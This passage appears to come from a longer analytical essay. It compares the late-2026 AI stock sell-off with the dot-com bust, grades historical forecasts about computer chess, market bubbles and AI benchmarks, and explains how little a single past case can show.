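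The midterm elections in November were another cause. Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and slower construction of data centres, and Bomey reports that voters overwhelmingly backed local moratoriums on building them. These results are bad for companies that sell equipment for new data centres, but could be good for companies that already own some, since a shortage would let them charge more. The telecom bust had no close parallel to this effect of political limits on construction.

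Nvidia also lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November amid a scandal that raised fears about national security. Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, was investigating the company's accounting. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but shareholders were understandably nervous after WorldCom. Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, and share prices soared. By Wednesday morning Nvidia had lost much of the gain, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026).

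Share prices were very unstable that week. On Wednesday the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell to about 20% below its October record, the usual threshold for a bear market, before recovering to close 17% below it. Share prices that move so much on one executive's return reflect more than the long-term economics of data centres. But Huang's troubles can't explain why the shares of Oracle and memory-chip makers fell so far, some from peaks reached well before October.

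Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, in the middle of all this. It raised $81 billion, the most any company ever had. The price then moved as follows:

| Date | Anthropic share price |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 |
| November 19, highest | $115 |
| November 20, close | $89 |
| November 25, early trading | About $79 |
| December 3 | About $120 |

In the dot-com boom, investors often bid up anything connected to the internet and later sold all of it. Anthropic's shares recovered while Nvidia's stayed far below their peak. This suggests that investors were distinguishing between AI companies, though two weeks of trading is too little evidence to conclude much more.

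### Fifty billion or seventy

AI stocks fell again on Friday, December 4, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia lost 7.8% that day, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 12.2%. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 and the S&P 500 at 7,297, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The S&P 500 fell even though more of its companies rose than fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). Investors were worried about AI in particular, and the largest AI companies were big enough to pull the whole index down.

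The $50 billion figure is about $20 billion lower than an earlier one. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the two figures counted the same business differently, so OpenAI had not lost the difference in revenue.

The difference comes from sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain such sales. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so OpenAI gave them a figure of about $70 billion, calculated using Anthropic's method.

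Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). If OpenAI's partners kept the same share and OpenAI already counted the other 84%, it would need $125 billion of partner sales, far more than its total revenue, to add $20 billion by changing how it counts revenue. So most of the extra $20 billion must be sales of which OpenAI now counts little or nothing, and the $20 billion isn't money that OpenAI can spend.

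Measured consistently, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $20 billion at the start of 2026 to almost $50 billion in September, then stayed there for two months. Annualised revenue is an imprecise measure. OpenAI's version projects recent use over a full year and adds active subscriptions, so a good or bad month can change it a lot. The third quarter's actual revenue of $10 billion is more reliable. Four such quarters would make $40 billion, which is about what one would expect if sales grew quickly during the quarter and ended it at an annual rate near $50 billion.

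People repeated the $70 billion figure with the wrong meaning, as they had the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, but journalists corrected the error about the $70 billion within ten days.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole. Users gave OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, a mixed reception, and OpenAI had cut prices to win customers. Forlini describes growing competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion in July and would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. If customers were moving to rivals, total spending could still be rising quickly. That would not help Oracle much, because its prospects depend so heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI was already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round at a reduced valuation.

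### Mackintosh's seven companies

The most direct comparison of share prices came from James Mackintosh, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal, whose owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI. In a November 22 column that also appears in Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026), he called the sell-off "remarkably like the bursting of the dot-com bubble". For seven technology companies that existed in both periods, he compared the fall in share prices from their highs to the end of 2000 with the fall in 2026 up to the time of writing.

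| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Average | 52% | 51% |

The averages are almost identical. The S&P 500 also fell by similar amounts, nearly 15% in 2000 and 12% in 2026, because investors moved money into duller industries in both years.

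But the list overstates the similarity between the two busts. The Nasdaq ended 2000 about 51% below its peak, and on November 20, 2026, it was only 17.9% below. It also fell faster the first time, losing 34% in the first five weeks. The seven companies make the busts look equal because nearly all of them make chips or other hardware, which the 2026 sell-off hit hardest. Because the list includes only survivors, it leaves out companies that went bankrupt after 2000, as well as AI companies that didn't exist then. Nvidia is listed for both periods, but in 2000 it was a small maker of graphics chips for video games.

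Mackintosh recognized the main limit of the comparison. A recession followed the dot-com crash, weakened companies that had nothing to do with the internet, and helped cause another deep fall in share prices in 2001. In November 2026, nobody knew whether a recession would follow this time. The American recession began in March 2001, a year after the Nasdaq's peak, so the absence of a new one after seven weeks means very little.

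The economic news since then has been mixed. The US economy had been growing at an annual rate of 3.4%, though part of that growth came from AI investment and would disappear if companies cut back. The US then lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of more than 80,000. Unemployment fell to 4%, but an economist quoted by Xinhua attributed this more to people leaving the workforce than to people finding jobs. Monthly figures are often revised, and 6,000 jobs is a tiny change in a workforce of more than 150 million.

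Mackintosh thought it plausible that a bubble had already burst, but only a small one in chips and data centres. Micron's shares almost quadrupled in three months, then fell by more than half. Shares in chip companies as a group doubled, then fell 43%. That still left the group 14% above where it started and Micron at nearly twice its starting price, so more of the gains remained to be lost than the percentage falls suggest.

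He worried that the fall could feed on itself. If lower share prices led companies to cut their investment plans, chip makers would lose sales and their lenders would lose money, which would reduce demand again. The telecom bust spread this way. Up to early December 2026, share prices had fallen a long way, but the companies that spend most on AI had not begun the large cuts that would start this process.

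### What would strengthen or weaken the comparison

Evidence about orders, payments and empty buildings will be more informative than share prices. The table lists what to look for up to the end of 2028.

| Evidence | The comparison gets stronger if | The comparison gets weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Nvidia's sales fall below the previous year's because customers cancel orders, as Cisco's did in 2001 | Sales keep growing, or fall only because of export controls |
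| Revenue from AI across all companies | It stalls near its 2026 level | It reaches about $600 billion a year by mid-2028, which would be on course for Onwurah's $2.5 trillion |
| Commitments | OpenAI or another large buyer pays late, and a supplier then can't repay its lenders | Large buyers pay on time out of revenue rather than new investment |
| Capacity | Finished data centres stand empty | They stay busy at prices that cover their cost |
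| Life of the equipment | Companies write off servers after three or four years | Servers still earn money in their sixth year |
| The wider economy | Cuts in AI investment bring on a recession | AI investment slows and the rest of the economy keeps growing |

The rows on revenue and commitments matter most, because almost everything else depends on them. If revenue doubles each year, the companies can pay for most of what they have promised, and lenders have little reason to panic. If it stalls, the customers for Redpoint's reserved data centres won't be able to pay. Falling chip rental prices would be harder to interpret, because they could mean a glut, as with bandwidth after 2000, or just that newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

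A further fall in share prices would only slightly strengthen the comparison with the dot-com bust, since rising interest rates or another scandal at Nvidia could also cause prices to fall. A recovery wouldn't rule the comparison out, because the Nasdaq rose by about a third in the summer of 2000, after its first crash, and then fell much further. Growing use of AI would be weak evidence either way, since internet traffic doubled every year while the companies that carried it went bankrupt.

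## How well people forecast chess and the internet at the time

Predictions made before Deep Blue's win and the Nasdaq's collapse are better evidence of what a forecaster can know in advance than analogies drawn today by people who know how both turned out. Later accounts of those predictions are often unreliable. For example, *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (Maharaj and Polson, 2021) dates Deep Blue's win to 1992, five years too early, in a passage about people who tried to predict it.

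### Chess forecasts from 1957 to 1995

Some forecasters relied on their knowledge of chess or programming, while others extrapolated from the ratings of past machines. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), the most accurate extrapolation appeared in a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted ratings from 1965 onwards and correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1997. The paper summarizes the textbook in only one sentence, written 25 years later.

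| Forecaster | Date | Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957–58 | Judgement | Computer champion within ten years | About 30 years too early |
| David Levy | 1968 | Judgement | No program beats him in a match by 1978 | None |
| David Levy | 1973 | Judgement | No program becomes an international master before 2000 | At least 11 years too late, judged by playing strength |
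| Kasparov | 1988 | Judgement | No program beats a grandmaster before 2000 | At least 11 years too late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Expected gain from faster hardware | Champion loses, perhaps as early as 1992 | 5 years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | Rating curve | Champion loses by 1998, or by 2000 | 1 to 3 years too late |
| Russell and Norvig | 1995 | Rating curve | Champion loses in 1997 | None |

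Herbert Simon announced his forecast in a speech in November 1957 and published it with Allen Newell the following January. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They also predicted that within the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value. Ten years later, the chess program MacHack VI had a rating of about 1440, slightly below that of an average club player.

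Levy, a Scottish chess master, made his bet with John McCarthy and other AI researchers. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He won it in 1978 by beating the Northwestern University program 3½–1½ in Toronto, and he was right about the extra ten years, since he didn't lose a match to a machine until Deep Thought beat him in December 1989. But he also dismissed an electronic world champion as science fiction, because he had seen so little conceptual progress in twenty years. He was right about the lack of new ideas, but machines became much stronger without them.

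"A Grandmaster Chess Machine", the Deep Thought team's 1990 article in *Scientific American*, recounts that a reporter asked Kasparov early in 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He said "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. By the end of that year, HiTech and Deep Thought had both beaten grandmasters. Kasparov later told the team that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat an ordinary grandmaster, but not him or his rival Anatoly Karpov. Deep Blue beat him while examining 200 million positions a second.

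The same article shows that the machine's builders could be too optimistic. They assumed that playing strength would keep rising with speed as it had before, and calculated that their next machine would be rated about 3,400, some 500 points above Kasparov. A lead of that size means an expected score of 95%, but Deep Blue scored 58% against him in 1997.

Some predictions in this record are too vague to grade fully. Maharaj and Polson mention that the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik predicted in 1963 that a Russian program would beat the world champion. He gave no date for the win, so only the program's nationality can be graded, and he was wrong about that.

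### Extending the rating curve

The table below uses the ratings of early machines to show what a straight line would have predicted at different times. The first line starts at the 1957 program, rated very roughly at 800, and passes through MacHack VI, rated 1,440 in 1967. Each of the others starts at MacHack VI and passes through one later machine. Every line ends at 2,845, the middle of Hsu's estimate of Kasparov's rating on the American scale.

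| Line runs through | Points per year | Year it reaches Kasparov |
|---|---|---|
| MacHack VI, 1967 | 64 | 1989 |
| Belle, 1983 | 48 | 1996 |
| HiTech, October 1985 | 42 | 2000 |
| HiTech, July 1988 | 45 | 1998 |
| Deep Thought, late 1988 | 56 | 1992 |

All four lines from the 1980s come within about five years of the right answer, whereas Levy and Kasparov were off by at least eleven years. So extending the curve beat the judgement of strong players, at least from 1983 onwards. The last two rows both use information from 1988 but differ by six years, because a forecaster had to choose between an established machine and a new one with only 25 rated games. Hsu's team and Kurzweil disagreed by about the same amount.

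The test also benefits from hindsight. It uses Kasparov's 1988 rating even for the earlier lines, and it assumes straight-line growth, which we now know was a good assumption. The 1985 projection that reached the champion's rating in 1996 benefits even more, because it uses the rate of 50 points a year that Jones calculated from four decades of later results.

Forecasts made shortly before an event should also be more accurate. Simon made his forecast forty years before the event, though he expected it sooner, while Russell and Norvig made theirs only two years before. A fairer comparison uses forecasts made at the same time. After Kasparov won the 1996 match 4–2, McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years. The rating formula converts that score to a deficit of about 120 points, which a machine gaining 50 points a year would make up by mid-1998. That estimate was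 a year too late, and McDermott's was further off.

Even someone who forecast playing strength perfectly couldn't have known that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov in May 1997, because the result of a short match depends partly on luck. The match was level at 2½–2½ before the final game. If Kasparov had won that game, Russell and Norvig's forecast would now count as slightly too early, and Kurzweil's might look perfect.

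People picked out the famous extrapolations in hindsight, at least in the sense that they remember Kurzweil's date more often than Hsu's. Kurzweil also made many other dated predictions. By his own count, 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct, but volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged only about 40% of them true or mostly true.

Kurzweil has since said that his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1998, but quotations from the book usually read "by the year 2000". A forecast with a deadline is easier to get right than one that names a specific year, because it is also correct if the event happens early.

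Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the textbook forecast an exception in a field where most forecasts have done poorly and suggest it worked because chess had a widely accepted measure of human performance. That seems right, since Simon's forecast about music would have been hard to grade even in 1968.

### Right about the bubble, wrong about the date

On December 5, 1996, US Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. He phrased this as a question and gave no date for a crash, but people remember it as a warning about the internet bubble. The table shows how share prices moved afterwards.

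| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Change since the speech | S&P 500 | Change since the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 1996 | About 1,300 | | 744 | |
| March 10, 2000 | 5,049 | +288% | 1,395 | +87% |
| October 9, 2002 | 1,114 | −14% | 777 | +4% |

An investor who sold Nasdaq shares that day and bought them back at the bottom, almost six years later, would have paid 14% less than the sale price. The same trade in the S&P 500 would have meant paying more than the sale price. If the speech was a forecast, it was accurate about how badly the boom would end but a terrible guide to when to sell.

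Robert Shiller, the Yale economist behind the Shiller ratio, warned the Federal Reserve's board two days before Greenspan spoke. His work with John Campbell of Harvard implied that American shares would lose around 40% of their value over the next ten years, after inflation. They gained about 50%, also after inflation. Even in March 2009, at the bottom of the next crash, they were only about a quarter below their level at the time of his warning.

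Shiller has a reputation as a prophet mainly because his book *Irrational Exuberance* came out in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. The book's arguments were good, but he had been making the same case when the index was at a quarter of its peak. CFA Institute's *Beware of Experts Bearing Forecasts* (2018) notes that he was again warning about high share prices. In December 2026, after the AI sell-off, the S&P 500 was still about 2.75 times its level on the day that article appeared.

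The hedge-fund manager Julian Robertson correctly thought internet shares were absurdly expensive, but he was too early. He had earned his clients an average of 25% a year for two decades and was managing $21 billion in 1998, according to The Economist's *How to spot a bubble*. His clients lost patience and withdrew so much money that he had to close his fund. He announced the closure on March 30, 2000, twenty days after the peak.

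False alarms during the boom made the crash even harder to time. The Economist counts at least 12 times in the five years before March 2000 when the Nasdaq fell by more than 10% and then recovered.

The economist Franco Modigliani did better. He had started selling shares about a year before the peak, and in March 2000 he told the New York Times that he would be wrong if the collapse didn't come. An investor who sold the Nasdaq when Modigliani started would have missed a doubling in price but come out ahead by early 2001. Still, he set no deadline for the collapse, so he could have kept waiting for it indefinitely.

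### Whether warnings are reassuring

Lamont, who was a finance professor during the technology boom of the 1990s, remembers constant argument about whether shares were overpriced. Journalists used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999, and American newspapers had been full of similar warnings in 1929. *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* uses this history to dispute Cathie Wood's claim that the 1990s boom was very different from today's. Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, was among the investors who drew comfort late in 2025 from the number of people worrying about an AI bubble.

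Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood provide some support for Wood. They studied US shares that had more than doubled in six months and then lost at least half their value. Klement explains in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* that in most cases the media said little about a bubble at the peak. His main example is Yahoo. Talk of a bubble in its shares increased about a year before they peaked, but had halved by the time they crashed. A quarter of the shares in the study took more than a year after their peak to lose half their value.

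The Irish Times' *Could all the AI bubble warnings actually be a positive?* (2025) used the same research to suggest that widespread talk of a bubble might mean no crash was coming. More than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey then thought AI shares were in a bubble. On November 24, 2025, the day the article appeared, the Nasdaq closed at about 22,870. AI shares kept rising for most of the next year before they fell. On December 4, 2026, two months into the sell-off, the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, so an investor who had sold because of the warnings would still have been slightly behind a year later. This partly supports both Lamont and Klement. Yahoo also fits both accounts, since people did call it a bubble but mostly too early.

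Professional institutions also disagreed about what was happening. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* reports that on the same day in October 2025, the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall and Goldman Sachs argued that the market was not yet in a bubble.

Large price rises, like warnings, are of some but limited use in predicting crashes. Earlier research on American industries found that when an industry's shares had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, they had a 20% chance of a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40% within the next two years. When they had beaten it by 100 points, the chance was 53%, which is a serious risk for shareholders but too close to even for a confident prediction of a crash. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) finds the same pattern in older data, but concludes that booms don't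 reliably predict crashes, only bigger movements in both directions.

### "Crying Wolf" and the cost of false alarms

"Crying Wolf: Media Warnings and the Predictability of Financial Bubbles" (2026), by Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of London Business School and the University of Cambridge, is the largest test of financial warnings so far. They used language models to read nearly 796,000 articles that The Economist published between 1843 and 2013, and compared the warnings with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a severe market crash within six months. Such crashes followed 5.7% of the time, according to Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026).

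Forecasters often measure errors like this with the Brier score. For each forecast, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the stated probability, o is 1 or 0, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

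Suppose a newspaper puts the chance of a crash at 20% in each of 1,000 forecasts, and 57 of them precede a crash. Each crash adds (0.2 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.64, to the newspaper's total, and each of the 943 quiet periods adds 0.04. Its average score is about 0.074, where lower is better. Someone who always says 5.7% scores about 0.054. Even someone who always says 0% beats the newspaper with a score of 0.057, although that forecast would be useless as advice.

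Real warnings vary over time, so they can be far too high on average and still be useful. In a made-up example with the same crash rate, the newspaper gives a 60% chance of a crash in one month out of five and 10% in the rest, which averages 20%. Crashes follow 20% of the months with strong warnings and 2.1% of the others. The newspaper's Brier score is a poor 0.085. But a reader who had learned to treat "60%" as 20% and "10%" as 2.1% would score 0.048, better than someone who always forecasts the average crash rate.

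"Crying Wolf" found something similar in real data. When warnings became unusually frequent, the Nasdaq tended to do much worse over the following one to two years, even after controlling for valuations, inflation and interest rates. The paper's index was also higher in a random bubble month than in a random ordinary month 74% of the time, and 94% of the time for the dot-com bubble, while guessing would pick out the bubble month 50% of the time.

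There are good reasons to doubt that the index would have done as well at the time. The Nasdaq only started in 1971, so the dot-com bust must account for much of the result about Nasdaq returns. The researchers also admit that their language models were trained on information about past crashes, which may have influenced how the models interpreted the old articles. For example, a model trained on accounts of the October 1929 crash may interpret an article from that September as more ominous than its first readers did.

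The study's preferred method put the probability of a bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%, higher than at the dot-com peak. Two alternative methods gave around 40%. News of the study came out in late November, when AI shares had been falling for seven weeks, too late to help investors sell at the peak. Portfolio reports that the researchers distinguish spotting a bubble from predicting when it will burst, because the warning signs often come months or years before the peak.

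Didier Sornette and his colleagues at ETH Zurich found a good way to stop forecasters from reporting only their successes. They first publish only a digital fingerprint of the document containing their forecasts, a code that would change if anyone altered a word. When they later release the document, anyone can check that it matches. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) describes their third set of forecasts, which named 27 assets they believed were in bubbles and gave a range of likely end dates for 25 of them. Nobody used this method for the famous chess forecasts, which is one reason people can still argue about what Kurzweil predicted.

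### What recent AI forecasters got wrong

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's results on several tests. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters mistook the flat start of an S-curve for the normal rate of progress and expected 13% by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50%.

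The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, whose participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025, the institute checked four questions about AI tests. On average, the specialists had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The specialists' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance by the end of that year. Their Brier score was therefore roughly 0.95, close to the worst possible.

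*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It described month by month how AI might automate AI research and then surpass people at everything. Early in 2026 the project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the speed described. Grading its own work could have biased the project in its favor, but it still concluded that its predictions had been too fast. For example, it had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of 2025, and the best models reached about 75% that summer.

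In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until about March 2028. A one-year delay would be a small error by the standards of AI forecasting, though progress could still speed up or slow down.

Dividing the actual waiting time by the predicted waiting time puts chess and AI forecasts on the same scale. A result above 1 means the forecaster expected the event too soon.

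| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Hsu and colleagues, chess champion | About 2 years | Nearly 7 years | About 3 |
| *AI 2027*, measurable predictions for 2025 | | | 1.5 so far |
| Kurzweil, chess champion | 8 to 10 years | 7 years | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| AI specialists, mathematics gold medal | 8 years | 3 years | 0.4 |
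| Superforecasters, mathematics gold medal | 13 years | 3 years | 0.2 |
| Kasparov, first grandmaster to lose | At least 12 years | Under 1 year | Under 0.1 |

Most of the people who expected too much were building the machines or had spent years thinking about how they might transform the world. Kasparov, who expected far too little, was the player the builders were trying to beat. The superforecasters had no such stake. They usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly, but AI's test scores changed quickly. Seven forecasts chosen for fame or convenience can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask how a forecaster usually goes wrong before adjusting a prediction.

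Predictions about AI's effect on jobs have sometimes failed in a different way from predictions about its performance on tests. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, since radiologists also advise doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the results. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He still thought he had been right about the direction and wrong about the timing, which is much what Shiller's admirers would say of Shiller.

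## How much one or two past cases can show

Anyone who uses the dot-com bust to predict an AI crash, or computer chess to predict that AI will suddenly overtake humans, is relying on a sample of one. No formula can settle whether a past case is relevant to AI. Even if it were perfectly relevant, a sample that small could show only a limited amount, and less than most people expect.

### What one case leaves open

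Suppose that booms like the internet boom end in a crash at some fixed rate. A forecaster with no idea what that rate is might start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After learning that one such boom ended in a crash, the forecaster should weight each rate in proportion to its size. A rate of 80% gets four times as much weight as a rate of 20%, because it makes a crash four times as likely.

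Adding up these weights gives the probability that the true rate is no higher than p. After n crashes in n booms, it is

P(rate ≤ p) = p<sup>n+1</sup>

For one crash in one boom, the probability that the true crash rate is below p is p<sup>2</sup>. The 95% range leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it runs from 16%, where p<sup>2</sup> is 0.025, to 99%, where p<sup>2</sup> is 0.975. The table gives the same calculation for other small samples, though the row with one boom that didn't crash needs a slightly longer formula.

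| Crashes observed | Chance that the next boom crashes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| 1 out of 2 | 50% | 9% to 91% |
| 2 out of 2 | 75% | 29% to 99% |
| 5 out of 5 | 86% | 54% to nearly 100% |

The whole interval lies above one half only after five crashes in a row. If a forecaster finds one boom that crashed and one that didn't, the estimate returns to 50%, and the interval rules out almost no values.

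Even these wide intervals are too narrow for chess and the internet, because the calculation assumes that the forecaster picked the case without knowing how it ended. People cite the internet boom because it crashed and Deep Blue because it won. A case chosen for its outcome shows that the outcome can happen, but gives very little evidence of how often it does.

### From a resemblance to a probability

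Most people who use these analogies already have some opinion about AI, so they need to know how far a resemblance should move it. The usual method works with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the outcome is coming, divided by how probable it is if the outcome isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that vendor financing (suppliers funding their own customers) was common in 60% of the booms that ended in a crash and 40% of the booms that ended quietly. The ratio is then 60/40, or 1.5.

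Someone who thought an AI crash had a 30% chance would start with odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, or 39%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength gives 6.75 to 7, or 49%. Getting from 30% to 90% would take eight such pieces of evidence.

Independent evidence is hard to find. AI companies have promised to buy far more computing than they can yet pay for, much as telecom companies around 2000 borrowed far more than they earned. This second resemblance may add little to the vendor financing, because companies that need more money than they have will often turn to both suppliers and lenders. If heavy commitments are only 1.1 times as likely before a crash as otherwise, once we know about the vendor financing, they raise the probability of a crash from 39% to 41%, not to the 49% we would get by treating the two resemblances as independent. Whole cases are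 often not independent either. Someone who adds Britain's railway crash to the dot-com crash has usually taken both from the same mental list of famous crashes, so the railways add less evidence than they seem to.

The 40% in this example is invented. It is the most important number in the example, but people rarely know the real figure. Finding it would require studying booms that ended quietly, which few historians do.

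### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to judge a new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. The choice of set can determine the answer before anyone looks at AI.

| Past case | Share prices or equivalent | Use of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Crashed | Kept growing |
| Electric lighting, 1880s | Crashed in London but not in Cleveland | Kept growing, but slowly in London |
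| Internet, 2000 | Crashed | Kept growing |
| Cryptocurrency | Bitcoin lost over three quarters of its value twice between 2017 and 2022, then recovered | Many people hold it and few pay for anything with it |

A forecaster might estimate the chance that AI use will keep growing by comparing AI with railways, electricity and the internet. Those are three successes out of three, so with a uniform prior the chance that AI will be a fourth is 80%. Adding cryptocurrency as a failure lowers the chance to 67%, and adding the Segway as another lowers it to 57%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about AI.

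I don't think all these sets are equally good, though, and neither would most forecasters on reflection.

 

Cryptocurrency is a poor guide to AI adoption, because over 60% of American adults already use generative AI and cryptocurrency never came close to that as a means of payment. It is a better guide to AI share prices, which depend much more on the behavior of excited investors than on whether the product is useful.

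Even electricity provides more than one case. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, describes how the same lighting system led to a crash in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps in April 1879. A few rich local businessmen financed his company, and they mostly kept their shares. In London, a company with the rights to Brush's system became part of a craze for electrical shares in the spring of 1882, and in mid-May its shares lost £600,000 in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to the stock market. London traders settled their accounts every two weeks, so they could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due.

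The London crash also held back the technology, which the dot-com crash mostly didn't do. Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the crash and a restrictive law that followed it for leaving London dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York had electric light. The internet's example alone therefore can't show that crashes generally leave adoption unaffected.

People also disagree about how large a change AI should be compared to. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes the use of "transformative AI" both for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine and for something far more drastic. A forecaster has perhaps a couple of dozen technologies to study if AI is comparable to electricity, but only two cases if it is comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and there are no share prices from the agricultural revolution.

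### Counting the cases that didn't crash

Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know why some inventions produce bubbles and others don't, so they needed to study both kinds. They compare studying only bubbles to studying only what champion racehorses eat. If every champion ate more oats than vegetables, that wouldn't show that oats help horses win, because the horses that finished last may have eaten the same. They drew 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 from earlier research on long economic cycles, which made it harder to select cases based on their share prices.

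The results varied a great deal. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Insulin saved the lives of diabetic children, and Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it at all. They identify four features that make a bubble likelier:

- Nobody knows how companies will make money from the invention, or which ones will. In the early 1920s the profits from radio might have come from broadcasting, from selling sets or from making transmitters.
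- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology.
- It makes a good story, which some event brings to everyone's attention. After Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927, there was a wave of 127 share offerings by airline and aircraft companies.
- Many of the investors are novices, who buy more readily when they have used the product themselves.

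AI had at least three of these features by late 2026. Its profits are highly uncertain. In Krugman (2026), *Bubbel Trubbel*, the economist Jason Furman points out that Google could win 90% of the search market, whereas chatbot users can switch easily, and Claude will even give them instructions for moving to ChatGPT. As for pure plays, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings note in econjared's *Updating our AI Bubble Call* that the public couldn't buy shares directly in xAI, Anthropic or OpenAI until AI companies began listing in 2026. AI also has a story that is easy to understand, and the release of ChatGPT drew attention to it as Lindbergh's flight did for aircraft. The role of novices is harder to judge, because anyone can try a chatbot, but large companies paid for much of the early building from their own profits.

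Goldfarb and Kirsch say that the four features are neither necessary nor sufficient for a bubble, and they discuss technologies that should have produced bubbles under their theory but didn't. After fixing the theory's terms, they also tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. This was a proper test but not a forecast, because they could already have known what had happened to the shares.

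Any count of bubbles also depends on the definition. Goldfarb and Kirsch use "bubble" only for episodes in which investors were foolish. In 1879 the Bell telephone company struggled to sell shares for $50, and within months they fetched $600. In the 1880s the shares of its successor doubled in under two years, fell by half, and then regained only part of the loss. Goldfarb and Kirsch can't tell whether these investors were foolish or had made a reasonable bet on a company with unsettled patents.

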